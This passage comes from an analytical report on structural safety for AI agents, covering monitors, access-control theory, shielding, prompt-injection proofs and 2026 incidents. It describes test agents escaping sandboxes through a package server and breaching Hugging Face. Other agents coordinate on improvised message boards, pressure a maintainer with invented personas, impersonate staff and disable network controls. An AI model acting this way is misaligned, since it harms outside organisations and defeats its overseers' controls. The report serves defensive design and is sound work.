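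The proof assumes that each deletion removes one copy. Suppose the nightly backup is on the same volume as the live database, and the gate counts them as two copies. The agent deletes the outside copy, which leaves n = 2, and then asks to delete the volume. The gate allows the request because it still counts two copies, and both are lost. The gate worked as its designers specified, but the last deletion lowered n from 2 to 0, so the step "leaves at least 1" no longer holds. The company could repair the proof by having the gate count volumes instead of copies.

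The model also leaves out disk failures and faulty updates that replace bookings with blank lines. An invariant covers only the listed transitions, so one missing transition can make the proof worthless.

For larger systems, engineers use a model checker, a program that begins with the starting state and repeatedly adds every state one transition away until it finds no new ones. If it reaches the harmful state, it prints the path that leads there. This is difficult when there are too many states. A model with 30 yes-or-no facts can have more than a billion (2³⁰), so analysts leave out whatever they think doesn't matter.

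### The reference monitor

The gate is an example of a reference monitor, a program that allows or denies each request before it takes effect. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force set three requirements for a reference monitor: every action must pass through it, those it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

Every action that has a given effect must pass through the monitor, whatever the action is called. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. For the booking service, a rule about deleting has to cover overwriting the bookings, shortening the time the company keeps backups, and closing the cloud account. PocketOS's provider did not meet this requirement, because its dashboard delayed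 deletions but its API did not.

The agent can tamper with the gate indirectly. It writes the website's code, so if the gate's program is in the same repository, the agent could change it in an ordinary update. The information the gate relies on needs protection too. If the gate counts every volume labelled "backup", the agent can raise the count by creating an empty volume with that label.

The gate only has to count and compare, so an employee could read its whole program in an afternoon. Nobody can verify a language model that way. A monitor that uses a model to detect dangerous commands therefore fails the size requirement, however well the model does in tests. The gate also relies on the cloud provider's servers, so the company has to trust their far larger software. Santos-Grueiro's gate for coding agents likewise depends on a trusted host computer and on every side effect passing through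 the gate.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor sees what an agent has done so far and what it is about to do. Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop the agent. Such a policy must meet three conditions:

- Someone can judge each run of the system by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
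- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, each of them states that some bad thing never happens.

"Never delete the last copy" is a safety property. A particular command would break it, and the gate can stop the agent just before that command. "Recovery eventually succeeds" is not a safety property, because however long the database has been down, staff might still restore it tomorrow. There is never a moment when the policy is definitely broken and a monitor could act, and stopping the agent wouldn't bring the data back anyway. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

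Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Recovery succeeds within four hours" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed once four hours have passed without recovery. But a monitor can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. Some safety properties are therefore unenforceable, and Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

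Researchers have since proved that a monitor that can also insert its own actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For instance, it could start a restore when the live database disappears, though the restore would still fail if the backup were damaged.

Whether a message reveals something about a guest depends on what the agent would have written if the guest's data had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happens. The rule "No guest data reaches outsiders" therefore fails the condition that one can judge each run by itself. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may send nothing after it has read a file. This rule prevents disclosure if it covers every way of reading and sending, but it also blocks harmless messages.

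### When rights can spread

The five-state proof was short partly because nobody could gain new rights. In most systems, people and programs create accounts, issue tokens and share files, so an analyst also has to check whether the agent could acquire a dangerous right later.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents rights as a table called an access matrix, with a row for every user or program and a column for everything they can act on. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the item in that column. Commands change the table. A typical command checks whether Ana owns a file and, if so, lets her give Ben the right to read it. Other commands create or remove users and files. A right leaks if a command puts it in a cell that didn't contain it. Leaks can be harmless, as when Ana shares her own file, so the analyst first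 removes trusted users like Ana from the table and then asks whether the remaining users could leak the right.

Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. Their proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time according to a table of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

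| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| Cell 5 of the tape | User 5 |
| Cell 5 contains the symbol X | User 5 has a right called "X" over itself |
| Cell 6 comes after cell 5 | User 5 owns user 6 |
| The head is at cell 5 and the machine is in state q | User 5 has a right called "q" over itself |
| A rule for changing the symbol and moving the head | A command that checks for these rights and replaces them |
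| The head moves past the cells it has used so far | A command that creates a new user |

Suppose a rule makes the machine write Y, move left and enter state p when it is in state q and reads X. The matching command checks that user 6 has the rights q and X over itself and that user 5 owns user 6. It then removes q and X, gives user 6 the right Y over itself and gives user 5 the right p over itself. If f is the machine's final state, the right f leaks exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine enters its final state, which is impossible.

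In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. Neither error was in the undecidability theorem, which still holds.

The imitation needs an unlimited supply of new users to serve as tape. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can answer the question, though its worst-case running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. They considered such systems unrealistic, since one command can't both create a file and make someone its owner.

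### Take-grant systems

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this theorem, according to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. It represents a system as a graph. The nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects such as files, which can't. An arrow labelled with a right runs from the node that holds the right to the node it applies to. Only four rules can change the graph:

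- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a node can copy any right which that node holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up a right.

The PocketOS deletion requires one step in this model. In the graph, a "take" arrow runs from the agent to the file that held the token, and a "delete" arrow runs from that file to the volume. The agent applies the take rule and then holds the right to delete the volume. Snyder calls it theft when a subject gains a right that no original holder granted, and he also calculates the minimum number of subjects that must take part. Here the minimum is one, which matches the one-event cut set on the fault tree.

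If every node is a subject, one subject can obtain a right exactly when a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects it to a subject that already holds the right. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because two cooperating subjects can pass rights in either direction along an arrow. If the graph also contains objects, the conditions are longer, but software can still check them in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, even though subjects can create new nodes without limit.

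The model is fast because it is simple, but it omits restrictions that real systems have. For example, it can't represent an employee who may pass on the right to read but not the right to delete. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a decidable class of systems with more varied rules, in which nothing may have more rights than whatever created it, and no two types may create each other, directly or through a chain. A company could apply both restrictions to agents that start other agents. A coding agent might start testing agents with fewer rights than its own, and the testing agents could never start another coding agent.

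The 1976 theorem rules out a general method but still allows proofs about particular designs. Harrison and colleagues said their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems. The booking company can choose a design that is easy to check. If the agent's credential can't create credentials or change permissions, the number of cases is finite and small. Such a check shows only that the model is what Bishop calls "safe", meaning that the right can't spread in it. He calls a real system "secure" only if it also implements a safe model correctly, which is harder to show and which people prove far less often.

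### Shielding

The gate protects the last copy from deletion but not from disk failure. Shielding, a reinforcement learning method that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, accounts for such events. A shield is a program that replaces an agent's dangerous actions with safe ones. Before the agent starts, software works out which actions are safe in each state, using a model of every way the environment might behave.

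Suppose the agent can make one copy, delete one copy or do nothing each day, and at most one copy can fail each night. The software first marks n = 0 as lost. It then marks any state in which every action might lead to a state already marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. The state n = 1 survives, because the agent can make a second copy before nightfall. These are the actions that the shield permits:

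| Copies in the morning | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make a copy |
| 2 | Make a copy or do nothing |
| 3 | Any |
| 4 | Delete a copy or do nothing |

The gate would have allowed a deletion at n = 2, leaving a single copy that could fail that night. At n = 1, even stopping the agent is dangerous, so the shield has to make another copy if the agent doesn't.

The guarantee holds while the agent is still learning, because the permitted actions don't depend on what it has learned. The learned reset policy from Eysenbach's team, by contrast, missed some dangerous states during training. But the shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If two copies can fail in one night, the software marks n = 1 as lost, then n = 2, then n = 3 and n = 4. No shield can then guarantee that the bookings survive with four places and one action a day.

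### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to the effects of powerful AI systems on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group several such proposals under one name and give them three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
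- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the five-state example, the states and transitions are the world model, "n is never 0" is the specification, and whatever checks the proof is the verifier. Guaranteed Safe AI would use the same three parts for much larger systems, and the guarantee could be a probability instead of a certainty.

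Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Informal testing is level 1, and automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that cause failures, is level 4. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a bound that the true probability of failure can't exceed. Writing such proofs takes expert labour, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to take it over. People wouldn't have to understand the proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm them. The checker is short enough for people to inspect, which is also why a reference monitor should be small.

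The examples range widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from C to Rust, with a proof that both versions behave the same. Another is a machine for making DNA that provably can't produce certain pathogens. One of the harder examples is a household robot that looks after people who need support.

### Can anyone model the harm?

The obvious objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody has adequate models or specifications for most physical and social harms. The suggested specification for the household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which would have to be translated into a formula before a verifier could check it. The booking company can define "the last copy is gone", but it can't define a harmful disclosure in a way that separates an ordinary confirmation from one that tells a violent man where his former partner is staying. A simpler measurable substitute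 may work in normal conditions but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they accept that even perfect physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people. They give several replies.

One way to handle an imperfect world model is to include its uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99% over the same number of steps, the error probability has to be about one in 100,000, and someone has to justify that figure for a world that the AI system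 is changing.

Another option is to have the model allow people any behaviour within a broad set, and to require a proof that covers all of them. This works well for the bookings, which stay intact whatever the manager types, but badly for disclosure. Almost any message could hurt someone if its reader might do anything, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all messages.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. Many irreversible harms, such as the PocketOS deletion, also require no planning.

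Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But some methods require more assumptions than others. Keeping a copy outside the agent's reach depends on a few facts about accounts and passwords, which an employee can check, whereas a proof that a robot will never hurt anyone depends on a theory of homes, bodies and people.

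### Machine-checked security for agents

Progress in 2025 and 2026 has been clearer on narrower claims about the software around an agent. CaMeL and Progent, for example, each come with a guarantee about their own design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security for a whole class of agents and proves results about it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The work runs to about 31,600 lines and includes verdicts on 25 small example agents.

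Dongol's definition compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys instructions in outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who plants instructions can tell apart only those secrets that he could also tell apart by sending some input to the reference agent. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so it doesn't count as a leak. A planted instruction to send a password reset code does count as a leak, because no input would make the reference agent reveal the code.

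The main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor rule that takes tools away from the agent. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent call, the agent is relatively secure whatever the text contains. The monitor must remove the tools immediately. If the agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret before it loses the right to send messages, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret out. The fence also stops the agent from answering the email. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor, so even a monitor that blocks everything would count as perfectly secure.

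Dongol also shows how an attacker can misuse a human approval. Suppose a user approves one reply, and the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. A planted instruction can then make the agent use that approval to send private data instead. Tying the approval to the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the secret is identical to the approved reply.

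The definition of relative security is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the assistant's normal task includes telling outsiders whether their guess at a code is right, and a planted instruction makes it send the whole code. This still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible codes, an outsider could already have told them apart with the right guess, even though the assistant would normally have revealed only a yes or no each time. Dongol points out this problem and also defines a stricter version.

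The fence theorem covers planted instructions that each cause a single tool call, at times that don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. It concerns leaks, so it doesn't rule out an instruction that makes the agent delete something. It also makes seven assumptions about the deployment, including that every tool call and every piece of outside text passes through the monitor and that the attacker can't see when the monitor refuses a request. An agent with a browser outside the monitor's control breaks these assumptions. The theory doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, including most coding agents, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

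## Why broad tool access weakens structural prevention

The booking company can list everything its redesigned agent can do, because each tool does only one or two things. Many companies instead give their agents broad tools, such as a shell that runs any command the agent types or a browser that opens any page and fills in any form. These tools can do jobs that nobody foresaw, which undermines structural barriers because they depend on somebody knowing what each tool can do.

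Suppose the booking company gives its agent a browser for looking up error messages and a shell on a machine in the test account for installing software packages and running tests. The agent can do serious harm even though it still has no password for the live database, no email account and no right to delete live volumes.

### Five causes

A general-purpose tool has effects that its designer did not list. For example, an agent might find a web address in an error log and open it to see why the page failed. If the address is a guest's cancellation link that works for whoever opens it, the agent cancels her room. A designer who had classified opening a web page as a read-only action would have missed this risk.

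Agents given web access for research have also used it to post on a large scale. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on the public internet during a web research task, most of them on an almost disused German-language wiki. OpenAI had apparently meant them only to read the web. The agents used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. SiliconANGLE reported that a moderator found the posts in June and began deleting them, and that the agents made backup pages. The researchers could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so they call their account of the cause a best guess.

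An agent can combine steps that a company permits to produce a result that the company forbids. Suppose an agent that manages room bookings has a "cancel duplicate booking" tool, which works only if the same guest has another active booking for the same room and dates. The company later adds a tool that creates unpaid bookings, so that the agent can test the payment page on the live site. The agent creates an unpaid copy of a real guest's booking and then cancels the paid original as a duplicate. That night a clean-up program removes all unpaid bookings, leaving the guest without a room even though each program worked as its designer intended.

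Checking each step separately tends to miss such results. Zheng and colleagues wrote seven multi-step workflows to compare their IntentCap system with simpler designs. Independent guards that each tracked part of the situation wrongly accepted five of the seven. Rules that checked conditions without tracking which source had supplied each value accepted all seven. Seven examples written by the designers of a competing system can't establish a failure rate, but they show that several sensible checks can together accept a workflow they should reject.

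*Found credentials* give an agent more authority while it works. Two years ago an employee saved the live database's password in the company's code repository and removed it the next day. The password is still in an old version of the program, where the agent finds it while tracing a fault. If the live database accepts connections from the test account, the agent can now change any booking. The company can search its own machines and repositories for credentials before the agent starts, but it can't search the rest of the internet, where public files contain other people's passwords.

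*Helpers* act for the agent with rights that it doesn't have. A helper can be a person, another agent or an ordinary online service. The booking agent can't release a room at a guesthouse itself, but with a browser it can use the guesthouse's contact form to tell the owner that a booking is a duplicate and ask her to release the room. The owner has the right to do this, and the company's permission settings don't apply to her.

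Finally, an agent can produce *harmful output*, which is text that the company asked it to write but that causes damage. Suppose the agent also answers guests' emails. A man writes that he and his wife are arriving on Thursday and asks when they can check in. The woman is actually his former partner, and when the agent replies "from three o'clock", it confirms where she will be. A check for personal data finds nothing because the reply contains no name, address or booking number. Persuasion is similarly difficult to prevent. A well-written explanation can lead a reviewer to approve a faulty update, or a guest to give up a refund she is owed, but an agent that couldn't write explanations would be useless to both.

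### Thirty tools make 24.3 million sequences

Combined steps are hard to test for because there are so many combinations. If an agent has 30 tools and makes five calls, the number of possible sequences is

30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 24,300,000

An agent with 30 tools can make five calls in 30⁵, or 24.3 million, different sequences. A computer that tries 1,000 sequences per second needs almost seven hours to try them all. But calls also have inputs. If each tool accepts just ten different inputs, the agent has 300 possible commands, and the number of five-call sequences rises to 300⁵, or 2.43 trillion. The same computer would need 77 years to try them all, and a real task can take hundreds of calls.

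With narrow tools, an analyst can examine what each tool has the authority to do instead of counting sequences of calls. As in the proof about the last copy of the bookings, she chooses an invariant and checks whether a call to each tool could make it false. For 30 tools, that takes 30 checks, however long the sequences are.

Each check has to cover every situation in which the invariant is true, including situations that have never come up. For example, the invariant might be "every guest who has paid has an active paid booking". The new tool for creating unpaid bookings passes because it leaves paid bookings unchanged. The cancellation tool fails because it would cancel a guest's paid booking if the only other one was unpaid. An analyst could easily have approved the cancellation tool last year, when every duplicate came from the same fault and both copies were paid. Adding a tool therefore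 means checking the old ones again. The company can fix the cancellation tool by making it confirm that the remaining booking is paid.

The method fails for a shell, because an agent with a shell could run a program that makes the statement false unless something outside the shell prevents it. The analyst therefore has to examine the files on the machine, the rights of the agent's login, the computers the agent can reach, and the flaws in the software on those computers. She can list the files, rights and connections with some effort, but she can't list all the flaws because some haven't been found.

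### Why a filter can't simply read the code first

A company might have a filter read each program before the shell runs it and refuse those that would delete the bookings, but no filter can identify exactly those programs. A program might carry out a calculation and then delete the bookings. It deletes them only if the calculation finishes, so an exact filter would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

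One such program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and deletes the bookings if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is harmful.

Computer scientists call a filter sound if it never lets a harmful program through. A sound filter must also refuse some harmless programs, because no filter can separate the two perfectly. In practice, it refuses many ordinary programs. It might reject any program that contains a delete command or builds new commands while it runs, and a coding agent writes both kinds every day. The company can loosen the filter, which makes it a probabilistic safeguard, or accept that the agent will do much less.

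The theorem is about predicting what code will do, and a permission check on the cloud provider's servers works without any such prediction. For an agent with a shell, the structural barriers therefore have to be outside the machine that runs the agent's code.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure everything its models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

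The agents worked in sandboxes with a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI relied on this as the barrier. Packages came from Artifactory, a program on an internal server that supplied software from outside. Many agents could reach the same server, and the server could reach the internet. From 8 July, agents used flaws in the server's software that were unknown at the time to send requests to the internet.

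Once outside, agents found credentials that users of Hugging Face had left exposed, including 14 in a single public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July they combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Agents also placed some of the private data in public repositories, partly in encrypted form. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and OpenAI could rebuild its servers, but no available action can guarantee that nobody else has a copy of the private code and data.

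OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on the package server, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR found that posting on the board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Communication between agents was therefore an unlisted effect, since a designer who reviewed "install a package" would probably not have listed "talk to other agents". The messages let the agents help one another, and a credential stolen by one agent became available to all.

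METR's figures are approximate because two of its staff and a contractor had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI says the agents in the transcripts were looking for the answers online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. The barriers would have needed the same repairs under either explanation.

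Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act. An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. OpenAI took the package server offline on 5 July after an outage, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

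### How far the incident applies to ordinary agents

A coding agent at a booking company has a different job from an agent that OpenAI has asked to attack software, with safeguards off and a very large reasoning budget. Many of OpenAI's agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

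Two incidents suggest that the lesson applies beyond cyber testing. On 8 May, during training, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task couldn't open the online documents it needed, so it tried to reach them by attacking the package server. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a protein database file left the first note asking other agents for help. Neither task involved hacking, but both depended on something the sandbox had cut off, and coding agents routinely run into missing files.

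OpenAI also points out that its products have safeguards that these agents lacked. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's commercial coding product. But OpenAI measured this after the event on its own models, and the safeguards make such compromises less likely, not impossible. If even one agent in a thousand finds a way out, it can write it down for the others, as happened in July.

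### Evaluations with an open connection

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So roughly 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained at least one such action, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

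In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on an alert human.

The harm occurred without any barrier failing. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but it misbehaved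 in other runs where the instructions were complete. The connection AISI provided for downloads also let the agents write to strangers, and the messages themselves were the harm.

Anthropic disclosed breaches from its own tests at the end of July, and accounts differ on whether its models escaped an isolated sandbox. SiliconANGLE wrote that three models did, and that they then hacked two websites and a security company's internal systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, which would mean the sandbox wasn't isolated in the first place. It adds that a malicious package from one model ran on 15 systems.

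### The probing of Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when a task was impossible. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told them never to give up, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't verified this. Unlike in the tests at OpenAI and AISI, the safeguards built into the model's commercial interface were on.

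On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and evaluation records. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and set up a decoy and a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reported that in three hours Epoch AI received 36,411 requests at the decoy and 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by reading the transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

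The two organisations then moved the test to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and reached the real site, because the redirect covered only one of the routes to it. When Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, an agent found another address. A further control stopped direct connections, but an agent got public pages from the site through an outside service that reads web pages on request. As at OpenAI, agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board.

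From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to further tests with internet access, and its site received more than 65,000 requests. In other runs, the agents had no network access. They tried to switch off what looked like the control blocking the connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. The control was a fake that the testers had put within reach, so nothing got out. These runs show that a switch within an agent's reach offers no protection if the agent tries to connect.

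Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events from October and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs admitted shortcomings in its procedures, including experiments without consent, and suspended all its tests on 2 November.

### Absent barriers and failed barriers

| Case | Barrier people relied on | Actual state | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
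| OpenAI, July | No internet connection | Present; agents got around it through a shared server | Private code and data copied from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | A closed sandbox | Absent through error, if the evaluations were misconfigured | Three organisations breached |
| AISI, July | None on the internet; AISI relied on the models' training | Absent by choice | None found |
| Epoch AI, 20 October | None between the agents and the live site | Absent | Staff impersonated; no private data accessed |
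| Epoch AI, 23 October | A redirect to a copy, then blocked addresses and a network control | Present; agents got around each one | Public pages read; no private data accessed |

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A barrier that somebody forgot is easy to detect. Before the agent starts, an employee opens a shell in the sandbox and tries to reach a harmless outside page. If the page opens, the sandbox isn't closed. An incident of this sort is evidence of poor checking, but it provides almost no evidence about how strong a working barrier would have been.

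OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that test because it had no direct connection, so the written assumption, "the sandbox has no internet connection", was true. But the sandbox also relied on an unwritten assumption that no service it could reach would pass a request on, and that assumption failed. To find such gaps, an analyst has to list every service the agent can reach, then everything those services can reach in turn, and treat each as if an attacker already controlled it. The booking company would therefore have to assume that its package server will one day do whatever the agent asks.

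The barriers at Trajectory Labs failed because each blocked only particular routes from a machine that was still connected to the internet, where many other routes remained open. A rule that allows only a short list of destinations is stronger than one that blocks a list, although any allowed destination can itself be used to get around the barrier.

AISI had reasonably accepted the risk of an open connection for earlier models but, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable. A company that connected its agent to the internet in 2024 has the same reason to reconsider that decision.

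### What companies can do, and what it costs

The strongest response to these incidents is to run the agent in a disposable environment without outside connections. The company starts a new virtual machine for each task, loads it with a copy of the code, made-up guest records and every package the agent might need, and destroys it afterwards. The agent can use the shell freely. Unlisted effects stay inside the machine, a password it finds in the old code gives it no access to anything, and the next agent finds no notes from the last one. Each machine needs its own store of packages, because a shared store would connect otherwise isolated agents.

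OpenAI is moving in this direction. It removed the package server from its research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the cluster. High-risk tasks may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only where the work needs it. Agents could still misuse that connection. In May, agents used the web service OpenAI had at the time to write to Hugging Face with credentials they had found.

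Isolated this way, the agent can't install a package nobody thought of, read this week's documentation or reproduce a fault that appears only when the website connects to a bank. OpenAI says it had allowed browsing and package access because some of its work needed them. The agent's work is also wasted unless something leaves the machine. At the booking company, that is a proposed update to the website. The employee who reviews it and the program that installs it are both helpers, and the update will run with the website's rights. A flaw in the update can still expose the guest list months after the company has destroyed the machine that produced it.

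A second approach leaves the agent a shell for everyday work and reserves the few dangerous operations for narrow tools, such as "cancel duplicate booking", that have hard limits. This works only if the machine with the shell has no credential for the live account and no route to the live database. Staff still have to make the repairs that the tools don't cover, and whenever somebody adds a tool, there is still a risk that steps will cause harm in combination.

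Narrow tools also protect only what their designers thought to protect. OpenAI's evaluation team would not have listed Hugging Face as an asset to protect, and AISI would not have listed a stranger's software project. If the booking agent keeps its browser, the company's bookings may be safe while the agent bothers or deceives other people or breaks into their websites.

The company can also divide the work among several agents with separate permissions. One agent reads the web and can't access the code. Another edits the code on a machine without network access. A third uses the tools for live bookings and reads nothing that strangers have written. Dividing the work this way did little harm to CapScope's small Python repairs, but harder jobs need more handovers, and every handover takes time and loses detail.

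Dividing tools among separate agents means that some agents act on requests from others. If the web-reading agent can send free text to the coding agent, that text can include a stranger's instruction, and the coding agent may do something the web-reading agent had no right to do. Zheng and colleagues require every delegation to narrow the rights passed on. This prevents the web-reading agent from handing over authority, but the coding agent can still follow the instruction using its own rights. The company can restrict messages to a fixed form, such as a package name and version number, but then the web-reading agent can't warn the coding agent that the new version has a known fault.

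| Measure | Cost in usefulness | Causes it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable environment without connections | No new packages, current documentation or live services | Helpers who act on the result; harmful output |
| Narrow tools for dangerous operations, with the shell cut off from live systems | Staff make every repair that nobody foresaw | Combined steps; harmful output; all five for harm to outsiders if the agent keeps a browser |
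| Separate agents with separate rights | Delay and lost detail at each handover | All five, though each agent has less authority to misuse |

The measures work better together, and the booking company can use all three for its coding agent. The agent edits code in a closed machine, a separate agent looks up error messages, and narrow tools handle the occasional change to live data. This setup is somewhat slower, but only a few things can go wrong.

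Some jobs can't be restricted this way. Suppose the company wants an agent that compares prices on hundreds of guesthouses' websites and negotiates with the owners. The agent has to reach sites that nobody listed, write to strangers and try to persuade them, so it couldn't do the job if the company closed its connection or limited it to preset wording. The company can still keep the guest list and every password away from the agent. But it can't make it impossible for the agent to mislead an owner or damage a website, so it has to decide whether the savings justify that risk.

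## Deciding about harms that no barrier rules out

The booking company has five choices for the negotiating agent, which could still mislead guesthouse owners. It can combine some of them.

| Choice | For the negotiating agent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the task | The agent collects prices and drafts messages, and an employee decides what to send | Misleading drafts that the employee misses |
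| Bound the loss | The agent writes to at most five owners a day and can't agree a price | Up to five misled owners for each day that nobody notices |
| Deploy in stages | The agent starts with ten owners who have agreed to take part | Harm to those ten, and problems that appear only at a larger scale |
| Accept the risk | The agent writes to everyone, and a named manager records the reasons and sets money aside | All of it |
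| Do not deploy | Staff go on telephoning the owners | Mistakes by staff, and the lost savings |

Companies often accept a risk without deciding to, because nobody has written it down. A record with a name and a review date makes it more likely that somebody will reconsider the decision when the agent becomes more capable. AISI was slow to reconsider its open internet connection in this way.

### The British rule on tolerable risk

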